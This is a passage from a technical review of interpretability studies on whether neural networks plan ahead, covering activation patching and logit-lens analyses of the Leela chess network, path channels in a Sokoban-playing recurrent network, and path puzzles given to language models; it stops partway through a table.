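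In positions with two checkmates, Cruz found a possible exception to the separation between lines. Each position had to have two different first moves that each led to checkmate on the player's next turn after a capture on the same square. None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles had this form, so Cruz constructed some by hand.

In one of these positions, the first moves of the two lines land on f7 and d7, and the checkmates land on g8 and c8. L12H12 linked g8 to f7 and c8 to d7, as expected, but it also linked squares from different lines. In the first version of the position, Leela chose neither checkmate and the links were weak. When Cruz changed the position to discourage some rook moves, Leela preferred the checkmates and the head attended to the relevant squares much more strongly.

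Cruz suggests that the cross-links may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. They could also be a mistake. The two checkmates are close to mirror images, and a head that matches "a square where checkmate happens" with "a square where a sacrifice happens" might not distinguish between the two pairs. The positions are also unlike anything in the puzzle database, and Leela's training may never have included one.

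Removing only the cross-links and reading the logits would help to decide between these explanations, because attention weights alone can't show whether information from one line counts for or against a move in the other. If the head compares the lines, a checkmate on g8 should count against the rival move to d7, so cutting the link between them should raise the logit of the move to d7. If the head has confused the lines, the checkmate probably counts in favor of that move, and cutting the link should lower its logit.

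Cruz found ten other puzzles in which the lines split later, after the same first move and reply, when the player can give checkmate in two ways. In the example with the strongest links, both checkmates supported the first move, though L12H12 contributed relatively little. This looks more like adding up reasons for a move than taking the best outcome, since a second checkmate doesn't improve the outcome of a move that already wins. The result also differs from Jenner's informal trial, in which spoiling one of two winning moves left Leela's evaluation high. Both findings rest on very few positions, and they concern different outputs.

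### What the existing data could still show

Of the four hypotheses, simple rules of thumb about the current position fit these experiments worst. More elaborate patterns that span several moves remain possible, and Cruz says the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from "sophisticated pattern matching". Single-line lookahead is also still possible if the network follows different lines in different puzzles. The most natural reading of the results is that the network follows separate lines, because each line seems to contribute to the score of its own first move. There is little evidence so far that the network compares lines before the output, but Cruz's experiment was poorly suited to finding such a comparison.

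Reanalyzing the 609 puzzles could still narrow this down, and the simplest way would be to read the logits directly. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, Maia, measures its effects this way because a move's logit can be interpreted independently of the other moves. For Leela, an experimenter would also have to account for changes that raise or lower all the logits together.

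Comparing A with the remaining moves avoids that difficulty. In the example with 45%, 45% and 10%, lowering B's logit by 1 raises A to 63% and the remaining moves to 14%, so A stays 4.5 times as likely as the rest. If patching 3B consistently raised this ratio, normalization alone could not explain the change. The comparison should exclude moves that start or end on the patched square, since their logits depend on it directly.

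The choice of measure can change the conclusions of other patching experiments too. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a modest change in the difference between two logits can look like a jump in probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that the words that seemed most important for recalling a fact depended partly on whether they measured probabilities or logit differences. Cruz's log odds avoid some of these distortions, but not the effect of normalization.

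To test for a mixture, we would need the results for each puzzle. We could then plot how much patching 3A lowers A's logit against how much patching 3B lowers B's. If Leela follows one line at a time, the puzzles should lie near the two axes, with a clear effect for one line and almost none for the other. If it follows both, many should lie well away from the axes. Patching unrelated squares in the same puzzles would show how large an effect must be to count.

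Some of Cruz's other caveats would remain even if the result were clear. The sample is small because the requirements are strict, and the methods may miss effects that are spread over many components. The results also vary with the type of position, so 267 non-checkmate puzzles may be a poor guide to Leela's play in general.

Reanalysis also can't correct for the choice of altered positions. Cruz required a single change to spoil both first moves, so Leela gives each of them a probability below 10% in the altered position. Suppose part of the network stores only how much better A is than B. If both lines get worse by the same amount, that difference stays the same, and patching the part that stores it has no effect. A network that compares the lines could therefore appear to keep them separate. Detecting the comparison requires changes that spoil one line and leave the other intact.

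## Layer-by-layer records of a chess network's preferred move

Patching shows what Leela's choice depends on, but not how its preference for a move develops during the run. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read a preferred move from every layer. A 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines puzzles in which Leela finds the right move partway through but then plays a different one.

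### Adapting the logit lens

The logit lens needed adapting because Leela rescales its activations after every step:

h_new = LayerNorm(α · h + f(h)).

Here h is the list of numbers for one square, f(h) is what an attention or processing stage adds, and α is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by learned scales. When Sandmann and colleagues set f(h) to zero in the later layers, they recalculate each LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation and drop the constants it normally adds. Keeping these constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

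Some versions of the lens train an extra translation for each layer, so that the layer's prediction matches the network's final prediction as closely as possible. The team left this step out because it would have hidden the disagreements between layers that they wanted to study. Without it, the output stage receives a kind of input it was not trained on, so a strange preference in an early layer may partly be an error introduced by the lens.

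### Strength and rankings

The team made a separate player from the input and from each of the fifteen layers, numbered 0 to 14, and had them play a tournament. Every pair played 200 openings twice, once with each color.

| Reading | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

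Layers 6 to 10 together add only 89 points, while the last three layers add 1,151. This larger gain begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information from future squares to the first move's landing square. Sandmann and colleagues think the middle layers build up this information and the late layers use it.

They also compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking, on 10,000 positions from games between computers. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

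τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of moves that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The median is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply. Counting only moves that reach the top five at some layer gives nearly the same result. In GPT-2, a family of language models, the agreement rises almost steadily from layer to layer. Late reordering isn't a feature of all chess networks either. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, found that the early layers of a chess-playing language model already identify moves that its final layer ranks highly.

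In the typical position, the spread of Leela's probabilities hardly changes across layers. If the layers started with many candidate moves and eliminated them one by one, we would expect the spread to shrink.

### One checkmate, layer by layer

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two turns: the knight goes to g3 with check, White's h-pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate from h6. The lens shows these favorites on the way to the solution:

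| Layers | Highest-rated first move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Four different captures | 21–28% |
| 6–8 | Knight to g3 | 20–27% |
| 9–10 | Queen to g1, a check that loses the queen | 47–49% |
| 11 | Knight to g3 | 39% |
| 12 | Rook to h6, a quiet move | 52% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% |
| 14 | Knight to g3 | 88% |

Across the layers, the preferred move shifts roughly from captures to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the sacrifice, which had already ranked first several times. If we scored this record like one of de Groot's transcripts, we would count eleven starts on seven different first moves.

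That score would be misleading, because a high rating at some layer doesn't show that the network has calculated where the move leads. The early captures seem to come from a simple rule that captures are often good. Sandmann and colleagues explain the queen check similarly, as a learned preference for checks by the queen. The check's probability falls from 47% at layer 10 to 3% at layer 12. Leela may have calculated that White captures the queen, or later layers may have added a different rule, and the record would look the same either way. An experimenter could tell these apart by changing the position so that White can't capture the queen, then checking whether the probability still falls.

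Two of the favorites in the table, the sacrifice and the rook move at layer 12, may belong to a single line, since the rook move also gives checkmate after the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the rook move as a way of building pressure on the h-file. But the logit for an immediate rook move to h6 depends on the activations at h6, where Jenner and colleagues would expect to find information about the third move just before layer 12. The output stage may therefore be turning information about a rook move to h6 next turn into a high logit for playing it now. One example can't settle this, but the lens could be tried on other puzzles in which the third move is already legal at the start.

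### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not at the last. They searched the Lichess database for such puzzles, using filters much like Jenner's. Leela still had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the moves before it had been played. The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

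In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture is the network's top choice at every layer from 0 to 13 and reaches 88% at layer 12. It then drops to 31% at layer 13 and 6% at layer 14, where a quiet queen move to c8 leads with 37%.

The capture was already the top-ranked move at layer 0, far too early for lookahead to explain it. The same problem applies to the forgotten puzzles generally. In 98.3% of them, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that simply ranks forceful moves highly will often pick the right move without looking ahead.

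The team repeated Jenner's tests to see whether lookahead was involved. They could test the effect of patching the third move's landing square in 5,597 puzzles. In 85.9% of these, patching lowered the correct move's log odds by more than a threshold set with random squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The lookahead mechanism therefore seems to work much as usual in most forgotten puzzles.

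To test more strictly whether lookahead caused the network to rank the correct move first, the team took 2,068 puzzles in which the network showed lookahead and still preferred the correct move at layer 13. They then removed the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's landing square to the first move's.

| Attention weights removed | Puzzles in which the correct move lost the lead at layer 13 |
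|---|---|
| The one linking the two squares in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The linking weights in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

These figures are minimums because the information can also travel by other routes. In a good share of these puzzles, the right move ranked first before the last layer because of lookahead, and the last layer then ranked another move above it. In the rest, the right move may have ranked first for some other reason.

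### A preference for safety

To find out what overturns the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and threats separately. For each layer, they calculated how much its move probabilities would change a feature c on average:

Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where the sum runs over all legal moves m. Early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

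The team then tried to weaken this preference by *steering*, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations. They calculated which direction most strengthens the full network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

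On that separate set, steering raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, where it can't have been restoring a solution that an earlier layer had preferred and a later one suppressed. Some of the recovery probably comes from making Leela bolder in general, which helps because so many puzzles start with a sacrifice. But a stronger preference for particular types of move doesn't fully explain the effect, because steering against three of the four safety-related features worked clearly better than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict.

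### Could the lines have been compared?

If Leela chose its move by comparing the outcomes of several branches, it should always choose a move that forces checkmate. The forgotten puzzles are therefore evidence against such a comparison, at least in those positions.

Leela's value output seems to strengthen the case. When the team ran the network separately on the position after each legal move, it rated the position after the correct move best in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example with the capture on f1, it gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and at most 0.3% after any other move, so a program that compared these numbers would have played the capture.

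But each of those runs starts one move further along the line, when the win is easier to see. In the original position, the value output doesn't see it:

| Average over forgotten puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| After the correct first move | 75.6% | – | – |

The 97.0% figure shows that Leela recognizes the win one move later, but not that it had evaluated the branches when it chose its move.

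In the same figures, the value output behaves like a forecast of what will happen if Leela plays according to its policy. If it gave the value of the best available move, the first row would show a win probability of at least 75.6%. The row shows 21.6%, which is very close to the 23.0% obtained by averaging the win probabilities after every legal move, each weighted by the policy's probability for it. This offers another explanation for Jenner's informal trial, in which Leela's evaluation stayed high after the team spoiled one of two winning moves. If the policy shifts its probability to the other winning move, a weighted average also stays high, without the network having to compute a maximum.

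The network may compare lines even when it doesn't choose the move that the comparison favors, because a logit can add up several contributions. Suppose a comparison of lines adds 3 to the logit of a sacrifice and a learned bias against sacrifices subtracts 5. The logit falls by 2 overall even though the comparison favored the sacrifice. The evidence fits this explanation in one respect, because lookahead still affects the final output when the move it supports isn't chosen. In the example, removing the one weight in L12H12 lowers the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

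The reply is reasonable, but it drops part of the original claim, because in a search over alternatives the comparison determines the choice, and here something else does. The reply also needs separate evidence that a comparison took place, because a network that follows only the line after the capture and then adds its usual preference for safe moves would produce the same record.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond the forgotten puzzles. The steering results imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles in the separate set are forgotten. Puzzles also tend to feature positions where the safe-looking move is wrong, whereas in ordinary games the last layer adds about 600 Elo points. Leela's choice may well depend on the outcomes of lines more often when its habits don't favor a different move.

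### Why the final probabilities can't count candidates

Every policy network spreads probability over the legal moves, and Leela's training gives a further reason not to count the likely ones as candidates. The policy learns to match the share of visits that each first move receives from a tree search outside the network:

target for move a = N(a) / Σ N(b),

where N(a) is the number of visits to a and the sum runs over all legal moves b. If the search visits one move 500 times, another 300 times and the rest 200 times in total, the targets are 50%, 30% and 20%. A network could learn to produce those numbers from the look of the position without working out a single line. The spread imitates the breadth of the search, which also depends on settings such as the random noise that the search adds to encourage exploration.

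In training, the search treats an untried first move as a certain win, so in practice it visits every legal move at least once. That probably explains why every legal move in the knight-sacrifice puzzle gets a probability of at least 0.2% in the final output, although many had less than 0.1% at layer 12.

Uncertainty also spreads the probabilities. Training penalizes the network by −Σ t(a) · ln p(a), where t(a) is the target and p(a) the network's probability. Suppose the network can't distinguish two equally common positions, one with targets of 90% and 10% for moves A and B and the other with the reverse. Its average penalty is lowest when it gives each move 50% in both positions. An even split can therefore occur because Leela can't predict which move the search would prefer, rather than because it compared two lines and found them equal.

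A network may strongly prefer one move even after comparing several lines, so the preference alone doesn't show that it followed only one. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it compared the correct move with every alternative and gave that move 93.1% of its visits on average. A network that compared just as many lines and had learned to match that search would also put nearly all its probability on one move.

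## Reading rival routes in a box-pushing network

The chess experiments gave little evidence that Leela compares lines before its output. The evidence is stronger for a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. In that network, researchers have seen two rival routes in the activations at the same time and found the weights through which one route suppresses the other.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Since there is no opponent, a line is a sequence of the player's own moves. The squares that a box travels along are its *route*.

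*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It usually has three layers, each with 32 *channels*. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network runs its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Unlike Leela, it can continue a calculation it began several moves earlier, because the numbers carry over between moves.

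The training also differed from Leela's. The network learned by trial and error, earning 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with a small penalty for every step. It never saw moves chosen by a search program, so it can't have learned to imitate one. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large network without memory.

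### Extra time before the first move

To test whether more computation would help, Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory had no grid, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own version, with 1.29 million parameters, and found that six extra steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. The network solved about 7% of levels only with the extra steps and about 2% only without them.

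Even without forced pauses, the network sometimes moves the player in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to pause for six steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of pauses, the player then followed the path it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. A probe for future box pushes also improved faster during cycles than at matching times in other levels. The cycles therefore seem to give the network more time to plan.

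Extra time could help a network compare routes or extend a single one. A test by Bush and colleagues fits the second explanation well. In their levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a quick point but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no pauses when the corridor had 2 squares, two when it had 10, and three when it had 14. We would expect this increase if the network has to trace the route back to the entrance before it can detect the problem.

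Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of pauses a level required with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. They found at most a weak relationship. The relationship would probably be stronger if the network examined branches one at a time, but not necessarily if it extended many at once.

### Routes decoded from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can be "never". Each probe has as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, yet these probes were far more accurate than those given the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

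The team then made the player wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the arrows became better predictions of what the player later did. In the levels that the team plotted tick by tick, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several grew during the same tick. This resembles *bidirectional search*, in which two short searches meet in the middle, often after checking fewer positions than one long search would.

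The improvement over 15 ticks is an average over 1,000 levels, but the claim that the network evaluates its plans rests mainly on selected examples. For each type of behavior, Bush and colleagues show five levels designed to make the plan easy to see. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down into a corridor, where it would cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, they take a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In another, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target, then redirect one of them to a different target. These examples show that bad plans can improve, but not how often they do. A network that repaired a single plan could also produce the same pictures.

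Two further sets of examples relate more closely to the cross-effect table. In five levels, the experimenters added a wall across the planned route after the first step, and the network formed another route each time. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The network switched to the shorter route in three and kept the old one in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. That would resemble the network in the table that compares moves in turn and ignores B while its evaluation of A is good, but ten selected levels are too few to tell whether this network works that way.

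### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues tried to make it take a worse route. They made two sets of 200 levels, each by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other, the player can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The network normally chooses the short option in both.

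The intervention adds a direction taken from the probe to the activations at one square:

g_new = g + w.

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and w is the direction the probe associates with a label. At every step, the team added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short option. They also added the direction for an arrow label to the first square of the long option until the player or the box had passed it. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by taking the long option. For comparison, the team repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size.

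| Layer | Player's path: probe | Player's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes therefore detect plans that affect the player's moves. The experimenters supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network computed the rest.

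The experiment is less informative about competition between routes, because it discouraged the short route while encouraging the long one. Bush and colleagues also tried encouraging the long route alone. This succeeded less often, but the drop was much smaller for boxes than for the player's path. Strengthening a box's long route can apparently displace the short one, although the added arrow sits on the box's own square, where it may simply determine the first push.

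### Why the first probes found no rival plans

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to predict box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. They still concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They saw the arrows for a box change from one route to another, but they did not find two plans present at the same time, or any sign that the network stores a value for each plan and compares them.

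However, their probes were poorly suited to finding rival plans. Each probe was trained to predict what the player eventually did, so it learned to detect the chosen route and ignore the others. It also gave only one direction per square, so if two routes left a box's square in different directions, it could show only one of them there. The team excluded the first five steps of every level from the training data because the plan was still forming then, but that is also when rival routes are most likely to coexist.

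### How the network builds and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network without relying on probes. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold parts of routes, which they call *path channels*. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the player will push it right. A route that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel followed by two in a "right" channel. Because each direction has its own channels, a single square can hold two rival directions at once.

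To check this classification, the team erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the board.

| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The path channels hold most of the memory the network needs, but the test would give much the same result whether they stored one route or several.

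The weights between the channels show how a route forms. The network applies small grids of weights, called *kernels*, at every square of the board. They do five jobs:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player, and activate the first few squares of a route beside them.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen a route by one square in the same direction, or pass activity to another direction's channel to make a turn. Separate kernels work forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for turns are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight ahead.
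3. **Stopping.** Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values that keep a route from running past them.
4. **Pruning.** When a route hits an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it, and the route fades.
5. **Selecting.** At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *winner-takes-all*.

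The researchers illustrate pruning with a level of 20 × 20 squares. The route extends backward from the target to a junction, where it can continue upward or turn left. The upward branch gets more activity because it is straight. It meets a wall, turns right and runs into a second wall. Negative values then spread back from the dead end, the upward branch weakens at the junction, and the left branch grows until it meets the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the dead end to be positive, the dead-end branch remained and the network planned a route through the wall.

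The team also tested this on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Forcing that value to be positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant pushes (more than about ten steps away) and in 48.9% in the channels for nearer ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because winner-takes-all selection also produces negative values in the channels for nearer pushes.

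Another test supports this account of how the network extends routes. On a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2 let it solve the level. When the factor was 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer abandon it.

A network could prune while considering only one route at a time, by following one branch until it failed and then starting another. Winner-takes-all selection, however, only matters if at least two directions are active together.

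### Two routes to one target

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which the player can push a box to its target by two equally good routes, either down and then right or right and then down. Both routes are visible after the first tick, with similar activity in the "down" and "right" channels on the box's square. Both then grow from the box and from the target. During the network's second step, "down" becomes stronger than "right" on the box's square, and "right" fades. The extension kernels spread the result along the rest of the board, leaving only the route that starts downward.

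The team then set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" box channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. The disappearance of the second route in the original network therefore depends on those connections.

A simplified calculation with invented starting values shows how a small lead can settle the choice. Suppose that at each tick, each direction's new value is twice its previous value minus the rival's previous value, with negative results set to zero.

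| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0 |

If "down" starts at 0.8 instead, "right" wins, even though its own starting value is still 0.9. This effect of one route's value on the other would appear off the diagonal in the cross-effect table. If the values no longer subtract from each other, both routes remain, as they did when the team removed the kernels.

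This is good evidence for hypothesis 3, that a network compares lines before the output. Cutting the links between lines changes which routes this network keeps, whereas it had no significant effect in Cruz's experiment on Leela.

The player's moves can also show that two routes are still competing. In one level from the 2024 study, a single box stands next to its target, and the player can reach it by two equally good paths. The player goes right for three steps, comes back and then goes left. When the researchers strengthened the right-hand path at the first step, the player followed it all the way.

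### What decides the winner

The two routes in this level are equally good, so the test can't show whether the network picks the route with the higher reward. "Down" wins because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, a difference unrelated to the level.

Another of the team's levels separates a route's length from the strength of its activity. One route to the target has 13 squares and the other has 7. The researchers started the network with both routes two squares short of the target. Both reached it, but the longer one arrived with more activity and suppressed the shorter one. When the researchers instead left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, the shorter route won.

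The network usually finds short routes without comparing the step counts of finished ones. Routes grow only a few squares per tick, so a short one tends to connect first, and it then suppresses its rivals before they are complete.

One could reasonably call this race a search. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also extends many routes together and accepts the first to reach the goal, without assigning a value to each finished route. The network also has something like a test of outcomes, since a route that runs into a wall fades and one that reaches a target grows stronger.

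The main objection is that the competition between routes doesn't account for the penalty on longer ones. In training, the network lost 0.1 points per step, so six extra pushes lowered its score by 0.6 points, yet the longer route could still win. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as choosing the plan with the highest value, and this competition doesn't quite meet that definition. In the later paper, they compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, an estimate of future reward, but acknowledge that the activity doesn't reflect the length penalty. They still describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

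That description seems defensible for finding a route, as long as "value" means roughly how strongly a route connects a box to a target. This is a good substitute for reward in Sokoban, because solving the level earns 10 points and each extra step subtracts only 0.1. A task where several routes succeed but earn very different rewards would be a much harder test.

The network has a separate output that estimates future reward. Probes can recover this estimate almost perfectly from the activations averaged over the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore think the network computes it mainly by counting the active squares in its plan. If so, the network bases the estimate on a plan it has already formed and doesn't use the estimate to choose that plan. Leela's value output may work similarly.

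A bigger gap in the evidence is whether the network compares whole solutions. The experiments show competing routes for one box, but Sokoban is often hard because of the order in which boxes must be moved and the way one box blocks another. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes. In one training level, the player pushes a box onto a target, removes it to put a second box there, and repeats this indefinitely. A network that compared complete solutions by their results should avoid this loop. Such failures are rare, but the researchers also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can for no apparent reason change which plan the network follows.

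### What depends on the grid, the memory and the training run

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and looked for the same structure. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the characteristic pattern of suppression between directions, so the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, they compared channels and weights and did not repeat the experiments with two routes. Bush and colleagues trained their network separately, and their probes also showed routes growing from both ends.

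The mechanism may not carry over easily to other tasks. Each channel has one number for every square, and a push moves a box to a neighboring square, so a kernel that copies activity to the next square already represents the effect of a push. Sokoban's boxes and targets also provide obvious starting points at both ends of a route. A chess network has no single target to work back from, and an opponent can interrupt every line.

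The 2024 study also trained a network without memory between moves, a convolutional network called a ResNet. A probe predicted future box pushes from its activations about as well as from those of the recurrent network. The ResNet forms its plan from scratch in one pass, with most of the improvement in the early and middle layers, and extra steps don't make the plan better. Recurrence is therefore necessary for the gradual improvement during pauses, but not for representing a long route. For Leela, the more relevant question is whether rival routes also compete within a single pass, and probes that predict only the chosen route can't answer it.

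## Stored alternatives and planned words in language models

Language models, like Leela, compute each output in a single pass. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained several models on a puzzle with two correct answers, then searched the activations for the answer the model didn't give. This avoids the weakness of the early Sokoban probes, which could only learn to detect the route the network chose.

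### Two correct paths and a decoy

Each puzzle is a graph of at most 28 numbered points, with the start at point 1 and the goal at point 2. Two separate paths of equal length connect them, and the model may answer with either. Each path is like a line in chess, but without an opponent. A decoy path of the same length leaves the start but ends somewhere else, and a few side branches make all the paths harder to spot. Each path to the goal has two points between start and goal in short puzzles and four in long ones. The prompt lists the links in random order. For example, if the links are 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, both 1 9 5 2 and 1 3 7 2 are correct.

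The team recorded the activations before the model wrote any of its answer. For a short puzzle this gave about 590,000 numbers, which a separate network compressed into one of 256 codes. The team also compressed the paths into codes. They then counted how often each activation code occurred with each path code, using only puzzles the model solved.

*Mutual information* measures how much one code reveals about another:

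I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))].

Suppose the unused correct path is P in half of the puzzles and Q in the other half, and the activations have only two codes, 0 and 1. If 0 goes with P and 1 goes with Q in 90% of puzzles, the code carries

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

about the unused path. Suppose the decoy also has two equally common versions, and the code matches them in only 65% of puzzles. By the same formula, it carries about 0.066 bits about the decoy. The ratio is about 8, so the activations reveal eight times as much about the unused path as about the decoy.

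Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured this ratio in models trained the ordinary way, to predict the next token, and in models trained to predict the next two.

| Training | Puzzle | Information about unused path ÷ information about decoy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Short | 7.60 | 92% |
| Next two tokens | Short | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | Long | 1.45 | 60% |
| Next two tokens | Long | 1.82 | 85% |

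All four ratios are above 1, so the models store something about the correct path they don't use. For each puzzle length, the model that solves more puzzles also has the higher ratio.

The ratio doesn't measure how much the models store. In the example above, a code that matched the unused path 55% of the time and the decoy 52% of the time would still give a ratio of about 6, but it would be nearly useless for predicting either. The short and long puzzles may also not be strictly comparable, because the paper's appendix describes two decoys in each short graph and one in each long graph.

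A model could also store information about both correct paths without having worked out either. In the short puzzles, the activations carried more information about the second point on the model's path than about the first, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backward from the goal. A model that starts by marking the points next to the goal would mark one on each correct path and none on the decoy, and that alone would raise the ratio above 1.

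The study also didn't intervene on the stored path, so we don't know whether that path affects the answer. Comparing the two paths would do little to help the model solve the puzzle, since they are equally long and equally correct. The model only has to find a first step that leads to the goal.

### Tracing back from the target

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle with only one correct branch. In a *star graph*, several branches of equal length start from one central point. The model receives the graph's links and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch in a single pass, without writing anything down first. The branches look alike near the center, so the model can't find the answer there.

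One solution is to follow every branch outward in parallel and see which reaches the target. Another is to start at the target and trace its branch back to the center. To tell these apart in a small transformer with eight layers, Xu and colleagues measured how its attention was spread over the links:

backtracking ratio = attention to links on the target's branch / attention to all links.

If attention is spread evenly over four branches, the ratio is 1/4. A network that mainly traces back from the target should have a higher ratio.

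The network learned most of the three-step puzzles. When it succeeded on those with three or more branches, its ratio was well above the even level, and its attention moved layer by layer from the target toward the center. It failed on the four-step puzzles, where the ratios for two, three, four, five and ten branches were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly even. Xu and colleagues say that evenly spread attention probably reflects "parallel or blind search". Blind search seems the better description, since this pattern mostly accompanied failure.

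The successful strategy follows a single line. A path traced back from the target never forks, so the network does not need to follow the other branches. Solving a star graph with five branches is therefore not evidence that a network computed five lines.

The network also solved the three-step puzzle with two branches, but with a ratio close to 1/2. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch outward and, if it doesn't find the target, picks the other by elimination. That would be single-line lookahead with a fallback, since the network would choose the second branch without following it. But a network that followed both branches would have the same ratio, so attention alone can't show which method the network uses.

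Adding depth and adding branches cause different failures. With ten branches, the small network didn't even learn to name a point next to the center. With longer branches it learned to do that, but then guessed among those points. Large language models handled ten branches easily, yet depth still limited them:

| Model | Deepest puzzle on which it beat chance |
|---|---|
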